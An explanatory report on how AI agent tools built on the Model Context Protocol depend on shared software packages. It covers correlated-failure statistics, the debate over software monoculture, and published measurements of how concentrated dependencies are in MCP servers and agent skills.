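# Fragility in the Software Supply Chain of AI Agent Tools: Shared Dependencies, Uneven Maintenance and Abandoned Projects

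## What are an AI agent's tools made of, and how can they fail?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, which are functions it can call to do things like query a database or send an email. The model produces only text, which ordinary software reads to perform the action. Like most programs today, that software is a small amount of custom code that depends on dozens of packages that other people, many of them volunteers, write and publish for free. A program's software supply chain is the code, maintainers and distribution services it depends on.

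Many agent tools connect to their applications through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in November 2024. Because both sides implement the same protocol, developers don't have to write separate code to connect each AI application to each outside service. Developers adopted MCP quickly. *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol* (Chidambaram, Dalle Lucca Tosi and Cabot, 2026) found 148,919 distinct GitHub repositories that matched MCP terms in June 2026, of which 33,319 remained after filtering out empty, inactive and toy projects. In July 2026, the project that maintains the standard counted close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main development kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The number of users can't be inferred from that figure, because automated systems download the same package repeatedly.

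### One tool call from end to end

Suppose a user asks an assistant how many orders came in yesterday. The assistant is the host, the AI application that connects to outside tools. Claude Desktop and the code editor Visual Studio Code are examples of hosts. The host's settings list its MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol. The host reads this list and creates a separate component, called an MCP client, to handle the connection to each server.

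Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* describes the following sequence. The client sends the server a `tools/list` request, and the server returns the name, description and expected inputs of every tool it offers. The host merges the lists from all its servers into one catalogue, which it gives to the model along with the user's question. The model outputs the name of a tool and the arguments to pass to it, in this case a database query. Some hosts ask the user for approval before continuing. The client then sends the request to the right server as a `tools/call` message, and the server runs the function that queries the database. The result returns by the same route to the model, which can then write "214 orders". Under the version of the protocol that took effect on 28 July 2026, every message includes its own version number and client details, so the exchange no longer needs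 an opening handshake.

Other people's software supports each of these steps. Few developers write the protocol messages by hand. Most use a software development kit (SDK), here a library that implements MCP for a given programming language. The packages that the SDK lists as requirements are its direct dependencies. Those packages need others, and any package that a program relies on only through another dependency is a transitive dependency. A package registry (npm for JavaScript and TypeScript, PyPI for Python) supplies all of these packages by name. An MCP registry instead lists servers and where to obtain or reach them. The official MCP registry verifies who published a server, but nobody reviews what the server does (Real Python, 2026).

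Where the server runs also matters, and *Exposed by Design* (2026) distinguishes local servers from remote ones. A local server is a package on the user's machine that the host starts on demand. It runs with the user's identity and can read the user's files. A remote server runs permanently on a cloud platform, and the host reaches it over the internet. By May 2026, the scanning company Censys had identified more than 21,000 MCP endpoints open to the public internet. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) describes how the host's settings file holds a launch command for a local server but needs only a web address for a remote one.

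### An agent with three servers

Suppose a small company runs an office agent with three MCP servers, one for its database, one that operates a web browser and one for email. The database and browser servers are local, and their developers wrote them in TypeScript and published them on npm. The email server is remote. Its provider wrote it in Python and runs it on the provider's own cloud account.

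The dependency tree starts at the host and has three branches. The first is the database server, which needs a driver for the company's brand of database and the TypeScript MCP SDK. The second is the browser server, which needs a browser-automation library and the same SDK. Suppose both use version 1.25.1 of the SDK, from December 2025. licenses.dev's *@modelcontextprotocol/sdk v1.25.1* lists 91 packages underneath it, 16 direct and 75 transitive. One direct dependency, the web framework Express, relies on 67 others. A shorter chain runs from the SDK to `cross-spawn`, which starts other programs, then to `which`, which finds a program on the disk, and ends at `isexe`, which only checks whether a file is executable.

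The database server's developer did not choose `isexe` and may not have heard of it. A fault in the database driver would affect one branch of the company's tree, while a fault in `isexe` could affect two, along with every other program built on the same SDK version. Anyone estimating risk therefore cannot treat the two servers as independent.

On the email branch, the company has only a web address. It can't see the software behind that address, and the provider could rebuild all of it overnight. If the provider uses the current Python SDK, that software includes the SDK's thirteen direct dependencies, or fourteen on Windows, according to Model Context Protocol's *Installation* page. Among them are `pydantic`, which checks that data has the right form, `starlette` and `uvicorn`, which serve web requests, and `pyjwt`, which handles login tokens.

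These trees also change over time. Version 2 of the TypeScript SDK replaces the single package with separate ones for clients and servers, according to Model Context Protocol's announcement of the test versions, so a server built on it will not depend on the same 91 packages. A tree can also contain more than one copy of a package. If a transitive dependency brings in a second copy of `zod`, a data-checking library that the SDK also uses, the developer's build fails with an error at a place in the code unrelated to the cause, according to Model Context Protocol's *Troubleshooting* page.

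### Versions, pins and lockfiles

Every published package has a version number, such as 1.27.2. By convention, maintainers raise the first number when they make changes that can break programs that use the package. A developer who depends on the package declares which versions are acceptable. For the Python SDK, whose package name is `mcp`, the declaration `mcp>=1.23` accepts any version from 1.23 onward, including 2.0. Adding an upper bound, as in `mcp>=1.23,<2`, excludes 2.0 and later. Installers normally pick the newest version allowed, so the same declaration can produce different software in June and in August.

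Pinning removes that choice by fixing a dependency to one exact version. For example, Cloudflare, whose cloud platform hosts MCP servers, tells developers to install exactly version 2.3.1 of the new server package. But a pin fixes only the package it names. If the company pins its database server, that server may still accept a range of SDK versions, and the SDK a range of Express versions, so a fresh install can bring in a version of `isexe` released after the company tested the agent. Fixing the whole dependency tree requires a lockfile, which records the exact version of every package, including transitive dependencies.

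Many agent setups don't pin a version at all. *Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,660 public repositories that contain assembled agent setups. Among the 1,063 with MCP configuration, 24.5% launched at least one server package without giving a version, typically through a line such as `npx -y @scope/server`, which makes npm's launcher fetch and run a package by name. The researchers counted declarations and did not observe what ran; the launcher may reuse a copy already on the machine. Their search also favoured repositories that advertise or distribute agent tooling, so the figure is good evidence that the practice is common in public repositories but much weaker evidence about how companies configure agents in private.

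A pin or lockfile on the company's side has no effect on the email server, because the company installs nothing. The provider decides what runs and may also change which tools the server offers. Such changes are frequent across MCP servers. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026), which tests how agents cope with changing servers, found that 54.6% of the tools present at the start had changed by the latest versions, with 32.5% modified and 22.1% deprecated.

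### How a server differs from an ordinary library

An MCP server is a dependency because the agent needs it to work, but existing tools for managing dependencies suit it poorly. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) examines how 1,723 open-source host applications declare, connect to and supervise their servers.

To find host applications, the researchers ran 46 searches on GitHub, 17 for phrases such as "MCP Host" in project descriptions and 29 for characteristic lines of code. They discarded repositories with fewer than ten stars (GitHub's bookmarks) or less than 10 KB of content, which left 6,994 candidates. They read 68 of these by hand, found only 21 host applications, and tested GPT-5 on the same 68. It labelled 65 correctly. It missed two of the 21 applications but did not label anything else as one, so the researchers used it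 to sort the remaining candidates into applications, servers, SDKs, documentation and unrelated projects.

To classify what the applications did, the researchers first read 50 by hand and drew up categories. A smaller model, GPT-5 mini, then assigned each application to those categories based on its most relevant files. It could answer "Unsure", and the researchers resolved most of those cases themselves. In a random check of 30 applications, 96.5% of the model's labels were right, so the errors are too few to overturn the large differences in the results. The sample is a more serious limit, because it includes only open-source projects on GitHub, and commercial hosts may behave differently.

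Most of the applications (81.1%) use an official SDK to communicate with servers. The rest use their own client code, which is legitimate but may depart from the specification. Most applications (85.2%) also keep their list of servers in a file, but the file's name varies. Of the applications that use a file, only 30.7% have one named `mcp.json`, the most common name, and 12.8% have one named `mcp_servers.json`. Security scanners depend on standard file names. They can find a JavaScript project's packages, for example, because the project always declares them in `package.json`. MCP servers have no equivalent manifest, so a company with ten different agents cannot run one search to learn which servers it depends on.

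The company also could not look the servers up afterwards, because, as Majeed and colleagues point out, there is no vulnerability database for MCP servers. Ordinary vulnerability databases do cover the packages that local servers are built from. One entry, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1616* (2026), records a flaw in the Python SDK through which a malformed request can leave a server returning errors until someone restarts it. But the company has no standard way to get from a line in its settings file to records like that one. For a remote server, it usually has no version number to look up.

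The other difference is who decides when the code runs. A programmer who uses a library writes each call to it, and a reviewer can find those calls before the program starts. An agent's model chooses tools while the program is running, based on the names and descriptions that the servers supply. In 62.8% of the applications, the model can run an enabled tool without the user's approval, and 20.0% of the applications also lack a user-controlled list of permitted tools. A team that learns of a flaw in one tool therefore cannot show by reading its own code that the agent will never call that tool.

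### Kinds of fragility and kinds of failure

Three conditions make such a supply chain fragile. The first is reliance on shared components. When many programs depend on the same package, a situation called a dependency monoculture, a fault in that package affects them all. A component's reach is the number of programs that depend on it, directly or transitively. The second condition is uneven maintenance. An SDK maintained by a paid team can depend on a package that one person maintains on weekends, so how quickly a fault is fixed depends on where in the dependency tree it lies. The third condition is abandonment, when maintenance ends and nobody will fix reported faults. An abandoned tool can keep working for years, until something it interacts with changes.

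Any of these can lead to a security failure, in which someone gains unauthorized access or control, or a reliability failure, in which the tool stops working or returns wrong results without any attacker. The compromise of LiteLLM, a Python library that many programs use to call language models, was a security failure in a shared component.

Version 2.0 of the Python SDK, released on 28 July 2026, caused a reliability failure. Among other changes, it renamed the component `McpError` to `MCPError`. The MCP project's own example servers for fetching web pages and telling the time still used the old name, and they set no upper limit on the SDK version. A fresh install therefore combined old server code with the new SDK, and the servers crashed on startup, according to Aident AI's repair guide, *Fix MCP Python SDK 2.0 McpError ImportError*. Adding the limit `mcp<2` to the launch command fixed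 the crash.

Model Context Protocol's *Releases* page had already warned that 84% of the more than 10,000 PyPI packages depending on the SDK set no upper bound on its version. All of those packages were exposed to the change, but probably fewer broke, since a package fails only if it uses something that version 2.0 removed or renamed. Still, Model Context Protocol's migration guide lists the renaming of `McpError` among the changes that "almost every project hits".

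How long a server stays broken after an event like this depends on its upkeep. An attentive maintainer can publish a new bound the same day, but one who checks the project twice a year may leave users to find the workaround themselves. If the project is abandoned, the workaround is the only fix they will get. Users of a remote server cannot apply the workaround, because only the operator can change what the server runs. *MCPEvol-Bench* reports that the share of remote servers that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0% over twelve weeks, and it attributes most of the fall to compatibility conflicts as the servers changed. These figures measure lost reliability rather than abandonment, because an error code does not show whether anyone still maintains the server.

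## Why does a shared dependency change the risk?

When version 2.0 of the Python SDK came out, thousands of packages faced the same breaking change on the same day. If each package had contained its own protocol code, its developers would still have made breaking changes, but at different times from the others. Sharing a component makes tools fail together, even if no single tool fails more often.

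### Correlated failure

Take n tools, each of which fails with probability p in a given year. The expected number of failures is np whether or not the tools have anything in common. The spread around that average does depend on what they have in common. Variance is the usual measure of spread, and for the number of failures it equals

np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)r]

where r is the correlation between any two tools. It is 0 if the failure of one gives no information about the other, and 1 if they always fail together. To get the formula, count p(1 − p) once for each tool, then add r times that amount for each of the n − 1 other tools it can fail alongside. Large populations contain so many pairs that weak links matter. With 1,000 tools, a correlation of 0.001 is enough to double the variance.

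With n = 1,000 and p = 0.01, the expected number of failures is 10 a year. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, is about 3 when r = 0, 32 when r = 0.1 and 99 when r = 1. Most years have between 4 and 16 failures if there is no correlation, but if correlation is perfect, one year in 100 on average has 1,000 failures and the rest have none.

Intermediate values arise if the tools fall into groups of equal size, each built on its own component, and a tool fails only when its component does. The correlation in this table is the average over all pairs of tools.

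| Separate components | Tools on each | Correlation | Standard deviation | Chance that at least one component fails in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0 | 3 | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 100 | 0.099 | 31 | 9.6% |
| 2 | 500 | 0.50 | 70 | 2.0% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 99 | 1.0% |

Sets of tools with the same correlation can have very different worst years. With ten groups, the chance of losing half the tools in one year is below one in ten million. But a correlation of 0.1 also results if the tools fail independently except for a single fault that disables all 1,000 about once in 1,000 years, and then the chance of losing half is about one in 1,000. *Models and Measures for Correlation in Cyber-Insurance*, a paper on computer attacks and insurance, uses a third possibility, the beta-binomial model, in which p varies from year to year. With the same average and correlation, that model gives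 no failures in about 65% of years and more than 100 failures in roughly one year in 40. Estimating r from a few quiet years therefore reveals little about how many tools could fail in a bad year.

Insurers care about shared dependencies because one failure can lead to many claims that they must pay at once. *A Fundamental Approach to Cyber Risk Analysis* (Böhme, Laube and Riek, 2019) recounts that cyber insurers received few claims in the 1990s and took this as a sign that risk was accumulating. Fear of a "cyber hurricane" then led reinsurers to stop covering cyber risk in the early 2000s. Simultaneous failures also harm software users more than the same number of scattered failures, because the obvious substitutes are down too and everyone needs the same few maintainers.

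### One user and everyone else

For a single user, a shared dependency lowers the risk when every tool is needed and raises it when one tool is a backup for another. Suppose each tool has a 1% chance of failing during the year. If an agent needs ten tools to finish its work and they fail independently, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%. If all ten fail only through one shared cause, it is 1%. If the user instead keeps two tools so that one can replace the other, the chance of losing both is 0.01% when they fail independently and 1% when they share a cause.

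Suppose 100 users have ten tools each, and each tool has a 1% chance of failing in a given year. If the tools fail independently, about ten users have a failure in a typical year, and a year in which all 100 do is practically impossible. If all the tools instead fail only when one shared component does, and that component also has a 1% chance of failing each year, nobody has a failure in 99 years out of 100 and everybody has one in the remaining year. Each user can therefore have good reason to choose the popular component, even though their choices together create the chance of a mass failure.

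Banking has the same problem. A bank that diversifies its investments lowers its own chance of failure. *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* examines what happens when many banks diversify in similar ways. Harvard Gazette's *A plan for better banking* (2011) summarised the difficulty for regulators, which is that making individual banks safer may make the whole system more dangerous.

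Assuming that only the shared component can fail makes sharing look better for the user than it usually is, because real tools also contain code of their own. If the shared component and each tool's own code both fail with probability 0.5%, each tool fails about 1% of the time, but the user of ten tools has a 5.4% chance of at least one failure.

The other assumption is that p is the same for shared and separate components. Freedom to Tinker (2004) gave two reasons why attacks should make p higher for common products. They are more attractive targets, and malicious software spreads faster when most of the machines it tries are susceptible. If popularity doubles p to 2%, the ten-tool user still prefers the shared component, because 2% is far below the 9.6% risk with separate components. But across all 1,000 tools, the expected number of failures rises from 10 to 20, and the mass failure comes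 twice as often. If extra scrutiny halves p to 0.5%, the expected number falls to 5, and the mass failure still comes about once in 200 years. When p differs from tool to tool, the expected number of failures is the sum of the separate probabilities, and the variance must be summed over pairs of tools.

### Reach

Applying this to real software requires knowing a component's reach. Direct reach counts only the programs that list the component as a dependency, while transitive reach also counts programs that get it through another dependency, as the office agent's database server gets `isexe`.

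Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues (2019), in *Small World with High Risks*, defined such measures for npm and computed them for the whole registry. They used npm's records of every release up to April 2018, covering 676,539 packages and 199,327 maintainers, and linked each package to the packages it needs in normal use. They followed chains of these links to find each package's transitive reach. Maintainer reach is the combined reach of all the packages for which one person can publish new versions, with each affected package counted once. It can reveal risks that are hard to see from package reach alone. For example, a developer who splits a library into fifty tiny packages may own none with a large reach, but an attacker who steals that developer's password can publish new versions of all fifty.

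Some packages reached far more of npm than others. The top five each affected between 134,774 and 166,086 other packages, or 20% to 25% of the registry. The number of maintainers who could each affect more than 10,000 packages grew from 59 in 2015 to 391 in 2018. To estimate the combined reach of several compromised accounts, the researchers added maintainers one at a time, always choosing the one who brought in the most new packages. Twenty maintainers reached more than half of npm. This method may not find the set with the greatest reach, so a different twenty might reach even more.

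Zimmermann and colleagues also found that the average package depended on about 80 others and, through them, on about 40 maintainers. The web framework Express brought in 47 packages, compared with ten for the core of Spring, a popular Java framework.

The study reports that a package relies on about 80 other packages on average, and that about 230 rely on it. By the study's own definitions, these two averages must be equal, because both count the same relationships from opposite ends. At least one is wrong or comes from a different set of packages, so neither deserves much weight. The figures for the top packages and maintainers do not depend on these averages.

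Reach is a rough guide to damage. It is calculated from package names without regard to versions, so it includes programs pinned to an old release that a new fault would not affect. It also includes programs that never call the faulty function. It leaves out private applications, which no registry lists, and the study normally excluded development dependencies, the tools that developers use only while writing code. When the researchers included direct development dependencies for `eslint-scope`, which an attacker had compromised in 2018, its reach came to more than 100,000 packages. All these numbers describe npm in 2018, so concentration among agent tools needs to be measured separately.

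### The monoculture argument

Security specialists were arguing about shared software well before anyone measured reach on npm. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) warned of the danger of running nearly every personal computer on Microsoft Windows, and cited an estimate that Windows made up 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002. eWeek's *Is Computer Monoculture the Way of the World* pointed out that the report was published by a trade association that Sun, Oracle, AOL and other Microsoft competitors had formed. The association stated that the seven specialists who wrote the report had reached their conclusions independently, and the technical argument can be judged separately from the case against Microsoft.

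Identical computers have identical flaws, so a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, can exploit the same flaw on each one, and one infection can set off a cascade. Spare machines protect against random breakdowns but not against a cascade, because they have the same flaw. Geer and colleagues concluded that only a mix of different systems limits the damage, and proposed that no operating system make up more than 50% of the installed base in government or in any critical industry.

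The point about spares applies directly to agent tools. The provider of the office agent's email server can run it on three machines, so that if one breaks, the others take over. But a faulty SDK release can make all three fail. The cascade applies less well, because a bad package normally spreads when people install or update software, without having to locate new targets itself. Pins and lockfiles can therefore slow its spread.

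Judging by the table above, the 50% limit would help only modestly. Going from one component to two reduces the standard deviation from 99 to 70. It also raises the chance that at least half the tools fail in a year from 1% to 2%, although the loss of all of them becomes very unlikely. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, Schneier (2010) came to a similar view of the report he had co-written seven years earlier, writing that "two is little better than one". He added that diversity costs money and requires expertise, and that computers with the same software still differ in their settings, networks and defences. The Storm worm outbreak was very large, but it infected between one and ten million of more than a billion possible victims, which is far from the r = 1 row of the table.

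Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, went further and called it a sensible defence to deploy a monoculture together with automated diversity. Their reasoning grew out of a workshop in October 2007 on a US Air Force plan to run practically the same software on all new desktop computers. The workshop report, Schneider (2008), in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, divides attacks by the mistake they exploit:

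- A configuration attack exploits the way someone has set up a system. Here a monoculture helps, because experts can prepare one careful configuration for everybody.
- A technology attack exploits an error in the software's design or code. A monoculture makes this worse, since the same attack works everywhere.
- A trust attack uses one compromised machine to get at others that trust it. Diversity makes this worse, because the attacker can look for a way in among many different sets of flaws.

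The balance depends on how common each kind of attack is, and the workshop had no data on that. Its participants believed configuration attacks dominated and recommended that the Air Force go ahead. They also expected attackers to move on to the other two kinds once configurations improved.

Trust attacks are a particular concern for agents because local MCP servers run with the user's identity. An attacker who takes over one server may get the user's files without touching the rest. Ten servers with unrelated codebases therefore give the attacker ten chances, and the relevant figure is again the 9.6% chance that at least one of them fails.

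### Does sharing make code safer?

Defenders of shared components claim that p falls as more people use the same code, because more users can notice a fault and an organisation can concentrate its expertise on one product. Schneier thought one operating system secured by experts was far safer than two set up by less expert administrators. Ten teams that each write their own login code will also probably make more mistakes in total than one team, and finding a mistake in one version does not help anyone find the mistakes in the other nine. In *Application Communities*, Locasto, Sidiroglou and Keromytis proposed using sameness as a defence. Copies of one application monitor themselves for flaws and attacks, and a copy that detects one alerts the others.

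Wide use may make a package safer, but only if somebody reviews it, and many users can rely on a package that nobody maintains. In a survey of npm developers, *Understanding npm Developers' Practices, Challenges, and Recommendations for Secure Package Development* (2026), some respondents added widely used but unmaintained packages as a threat in their own words. Popularity may therefore make a package more attractive to attackers without leading to more review or maintenance.

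Another advantage of sharing a library is that its maintainer can fix a flaw once for every program that uses it. If ten programs each had their own version of the flaw, ten developers would have to find and fix it. But the developers of programs that share a library still have to update to the fixed version. Zimmermann and colleagues point out that a lockfile keeps the vulnerable version in place until the developer generates a new one, and they cite earlier work by Decan, Mens and Constantinou, who found more than half of dependent packages still affected after the release of a fix. The Slammer worm likewise spread among Windows computers that lacked a patch Microsoft had published six months earlier.

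A single repair to a shared dependency can benefit many packages, but it depends on an active maintainer and on users who update. Zimmermann and colleagues found that for most of the years they studied, between 30% and 40% of npm packages relied on code with a publicly known vulnerability and no available patch. About two thirds of security advisories had no patch, although many of these concerned deliberately malicious packages, which cannot be fixed.

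### Which faults does diversity limit?

Diversity helps most against faults that belong to one implementation, such as a programming error in an SDK, a malicious release or a breaking change. For example, the renaming of `McpError` did not affect servers that did not use the Python SDK. Diversity limits how many users fail together, but it does little for a user whose own tool has failed. David Parnas made this point about operating systems in his August 2007 column in Communications of the ACM. When a Canadian tax system failed, nobody could file a return, and running Ireland's system on different software would not have helped. He argued that diversity improves reliability only if there is a spare that can do the whole job, does not depend on the same resources, has a fundamentally different design and works properly with the original. The office agent has only one database server, so it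 fails the first condition whatever SDKs other companies use.

Software can also generate diversity automatically by varying details such as where a program keeps its data in memory, without changing the program's behaviour. *N-Variant Systems* describes variations that detect attacks which depend on exact memory addresses or injected code. Birman and Schneider wanted to combine this kind of diversity with a monoculture, but it is less useful for agent tools. According to their 2008 workshop report, the technique did not then handle interpreted languages, which include JavaScript and Python, and it often turns a break-in into a crash, so it protects data better than availability. It also cannot protect against a malicious release or a renamed function, because every variant runs the code it was given.

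Other faults can recur even when different people write the code. Parnas noted that programmers tend to overlook the same unusual cases, so independent programs can fail on the same input. A flaw in the Model Context Protocol itself would affect every SDK that follows it correctly, which is why the workshop counted standards as a form of monoculture. A rival SDK offers little protection against another's failure if both rely on the same package further down, or if one maintainer's account can publish to both.

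## How concentrated are the dependencies of agent tools?

Guo, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, listed the packages used by each of 8,060 MCP servers and concluded that the servers suffer from "dependency monocultures". Their counts are a good starting point, but they support that conclusion for fewer components than the paper suggests.

### A crawl of six marketplaces

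Guo and colleagues collected listings from six marketplaces (websites that catalogue MCP servers): MCP.so, MCP Market, PulseMCP, Smithery, MCP Servers and Cursor Directory. They describe the crawl as lasting 14 days, but the dates they give, 26 July to 12 September 2025, span seven weeks. Because many servers appear in several marketplaces, their program merged entries that shared a GitHub address or closely resembled each other in name, description, author and licence, and people checked the doubtful matches.

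Automatic rules then removed placeholders, unmodified templates, unchanged copies, and projects without a code change in 12 months. The last rule can't have worked as described, since 21.9% of the remaining servers had been inactive for more than a year. In a manual check of 500 entries, the filter was 93.5% accurate at detecting invalid servers.

The paper's totals are inconsistent. The introduction gives 17,630 entries before filtering and 8,656 after, while the table of marketplaces gives 17,313 and 8,401 (8,060 servers and 341 client programs). The filtered totals differ by 255, as do the paper's two figures for the servers that the filter removed, 8,635 and 8,890. The researchers probably dropped a further batch of servers and did not update every passage. That would not explain the gap of 317 between the raw totals, but neither gap is large enough to matter for the shares below. A bigger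 limitation is that 7,223 of the 8,060 servers (90%) appear on MCP.so, so the sample mostly reflects what that one marketplace lists.

The researchers listed the packages that each server's repository declares as dependencies, counted how many servers declare each one, and ranked the top 20 in each language.

| Language | Servers | Share of sample | Libraries the paper singles out |
|---|---|---|---|
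| JavaScript | 4,433 | 55.0% | `zod`, `axios` |
| Python | 3,087 | 38.3% | `pydantic`, `requests` |
| Go | 331 | 4.1% | `yaml.v3`, `grpc` |
| Java | 126 | 1.6% | Spring |
| Rust | 76 | 0.9% | `serde` |

The JavaScript row apparently includes TypeScript, which the paper discusses but does not count separately. Besides the data-checking libraries `zod` and `pydantic`, the table lists `axios` and `requests`, which send web requests, and Spring, a framework for Java applications. The paper's bar charts show how many servers use each library, but its text describes these counts only with words such as "frequently" and "overwhelmingly".

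The languages are broadly similar in other collections. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) gathered more than 10,000 servers and counted 3,221 in Python, 2,908 in TypeScript alone and 1,556 in a mix of TypeScript and JavaScript. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, collected 67,057 servers from six registries and found that Python was the most common language. They counted JavaScript and TypeScript separately, so Python could rank first even if those two combined outnumber it.

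### Does "monoculture" fit?

A flaw in Spring could affect at most 1.6% of the servers in Guo and colleagues' sample, even if all 126 Java servers used it. Spring is their main example of a monoculture, and they warn that a critical flaw in it, like the SpringShell flaw of 2022 that let attackers run code remotely, could affect "a large fraction of MCP servers" at once. For `grpc`, their example from Go, the maximum is 4.1%. They also mention the Slack and GitHub connectors that Ruby servers import, but a flaw in those could affect at most seven servers, because the five languages in the table account for all the others.

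These ceilings are based on the number of servers, and the crawl can't distinguish widely used servers from unused ones. One Java server with thousands of users could matter more than a hundred servers that nobody runs.

The paper also calls the combined 93% share of JavaScript and Python a supply-chain monoculture, but two programs in the same language may have no package in common. Unless servers mix languages, a flaw in an npm package can reach at most 55.0% of the sample and a flaw in a PyPI package at most 38.3%. Servers in the same language do share a registry, an installer and the program that runs their code, such as Node.js for JavaScript. If npm went down, new installations of more than half of the servers in the sample could become impossible, while copies already running would keep working.

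The word fits `pydantic`, `zod`, `axios` and `requests` better, because these packages serve the two large language groups. How well it fits depends on the share of servers that use each one. Counting declarations will understate the use of `pydantic`, because the official Python SDK requires it, so every server built on that SDK has it whether or not the developer listed it.

### Three measures of concentration

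To see what a better measurement would involve, suppose there are six servers, with A, B, C and D written in TypeScript and E and F in Python. A and B each declare both the TypeScript SDK and a web-request library. C declares only the SDK. D declares only the web-request library, because its developer wrote the protocol code by hand. E declares the Python SDK, and F declares that SDK and a validation library.

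These packages have dependencies of their own. In this example, the TypeScript SDK and the web-request library both need the same small text parser, and the Python SDK needs the validation library.

| Component | Servers that declare it | Servers it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| TypeScript SDK | A, B, C (50%) | A, B, C (50%) |
| Web-request library | A, B, D (50%) | A, B, D (50%) |
| Text parser | none | A, B, C, D (67%) |
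| Python SDK | E, F (33%) | E, F (33%) |
| Validation library | F (17%) | E, F (33%) |

The middle column shows the simplest measure, the share of servers that declare a package. The last column shows transitive reach as a share of all servers. The text parser ranks first in the last column, although no server declares it. Server A gets the parser through both the SDK and the web-request library, but counts only once toward the parser's reach.

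Neither column gives the damage if several components fail together, because the servers they reach can overlap. Let R(c) be the set of servers that component c reaches, and n the number of servers. If k components fail, the share affected is the size of the union of their sets, divided by n:

|R(c₁) ∪ R(c₂) ∪ … ∪ R(cₖ)| / n

The worst case for a given k is the largest value of this for any choice of k components. For k = 1, it is 67%, from the text parser. Adding the TypeScript SDK, one of the two components with the next-highest reach, does not increase the total, because the parser already reaches A, B and C. Adding the Python SDK instead raises it to 100%. A researcher who had only the declarations would put the worst pair at 83% and leave out the parser.

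Checking every combination is impractical for thousands of packages, so researchers can instead use the one-at-a-time method that Zimmermann and colleagues applied to npm maintainers. For problems of this type, the method always reaches at least 63% of the maximum.

Published studies often report other, easily misread statistics, such as a package's share of all dependency links. The six servers declare nine links in total, three of them to the TypeScript SDK. The SDK's share of links is therefore 33%, although half the servers use it.

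Another is the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality. It is 0 when every package has the same number of dependents and approaches 1 when a few packages have nearly all of them. It can be high even when no single package reaches many programs. If 500 out of 10,000 packages have 100 dependents each and the rest have none, the Gini coefficient is 0.95, but the top 20 packages receive only 4% of the links.

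Jia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found a similar combination among agent skills, which are files of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that tell an agent how to do a particular task. For *Skills Are Not Islands*, they downloaded 1,434,046 skills from GitHub, using a catalogue's listings from 6 June 2026, and wrote a program to extract each skill's dependencies from its text and code. They tested the program on 500 skills that two researchers had labelled by hand. It found 98% of the dependencies in those skills, and 92% of the dependencies it reported were real.

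The Gini coefficient for packages was 0.944, compared with 0.87 for npm, and Jia and colleagues infer that reuse is converging on a few hubs. But the top 20 packages received only about 8.8% of the package links, and only 15.48% of skills directly required any package. Among skills, dependence on packages is very unequal, but these figures do not show that the failure of any one package would affect a large share of skills.

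### Dependencies that nobody declared

How much a list of declarations leaves out depends on the programming language. Arafat (2025), in *How Deep Does Your Dependency Tree Go?*, took 50 popular projects from each of ten package registries and used the registries' own installation tools to find all their dependencies. For each project, he calculated an amplification factor:

α = transitive dependencies / max(direct dependencies, 1)

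The average ratio of transitive to direct dependencies was 4.32 for npm, 1.50 for PyPI and 24.70 for Maven, the main registry for Java. The TypeScript SDK version in the office agent has 16 direct and 75 transitive dependencies, a ratio of 4.7, which is close to the npm average.

A few projects with very large dependency trees raise these averages. The average npm project had 30.9 direct dependencies and 52.8 transitive ones, or only 1.7 transitive dependencies for each direct one. Across all projects combined, direct dependencies, the ones a project declares, make up about 37% of the packages for npm, 41% for PyPI and 7% for Maven. The sample consists of popular projects rather than agent tools, and the npm figures include packages that developers need only while writing code. Still, a census that counts only declared dependencies probably misses more than half of the packages involved.

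Jia and colleagues found that reuse hides packages in the same way among skills. The npm package `rimraf`, which deletes folders, is a direct dependency of 1,495 skills, and another 5,160 depend on it only through other skills they reuse. Across all npm packages, 71.87% of skills' dependencies on packages came through another skill. In an extreme case, a skill for designing web pages in the style of Windows 95 lists three other skills and no packages, but its full dependency tree contains 1,754 packages.

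Even the full reach of `rimraf`, 6,655 skills, is less than 0.5% of the collection. The ratio of hidden to visible dependencies can therefore be high even when only a small share of tools is at risk. The study also counts anything that the instructions or scripts call for as a dependency, though an agent may never install it.

Declarations also miss other dependencies. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not capture proprietary modules or packages that a program loads while running. If a developer copies a library's source code into a project, the library does not appear in any package list. The code running on a remote server may differ from the code in its public repository. Counts of declarations are therefore a rough lower estimate of reach, though an individual count can be too high because developers may declare packages they never use.

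### Evidence from language-model software

*Unveiling Large Language Model Supply Chain* (Hu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) provides a fuller dependency graph, covering language-model software in general. The researchers searched PyPI and npm for terms such as "LLM", "chatbot" and "agent", which returned 54,393 packages. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, sorted these by their descriptions, and the researchers reviewed the unclear cases. They kept 13,486 packages, 10,354 from PyPI and 3,132 from npm. A manual check of 270 packages found 94.8% correctly classified. The simplified graph, which uses only the latest version of each package, has 28,704 dependency links.

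The `openai` package, a library for using OpenAI's models, had the most direct dependents, at 1,891. About 2,485 packages, or 18% of the graph, depended on it directly or indirectly. The data-analysis library `pandas` had 1,864 direct dependents, and `transformers`, a library for running and training models, had 1,043. By contrast, 99.3% of packages had fewer than five.

According to the study, the top five packages account for 37.3% of all "downstream chains". They average 1,207 direct dependents, which gives them about 21% of the links in the graph. Neither percentage is the share of packages that would be affected if all five failed, because one package can belong to many chains and depend on several of the five. Calculating that share would require counting each package that depends on any of the five, directly or indirectly, only once.

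The study's dependency trees give a better indication of concentration. The study defines each tree as a package that needs nothing else in the graph, together with every package that relies on it. Half of the 2,571 trees contain only two packages, but the largest contains 5,205, so about 39% of the graph appears to depend on one package.

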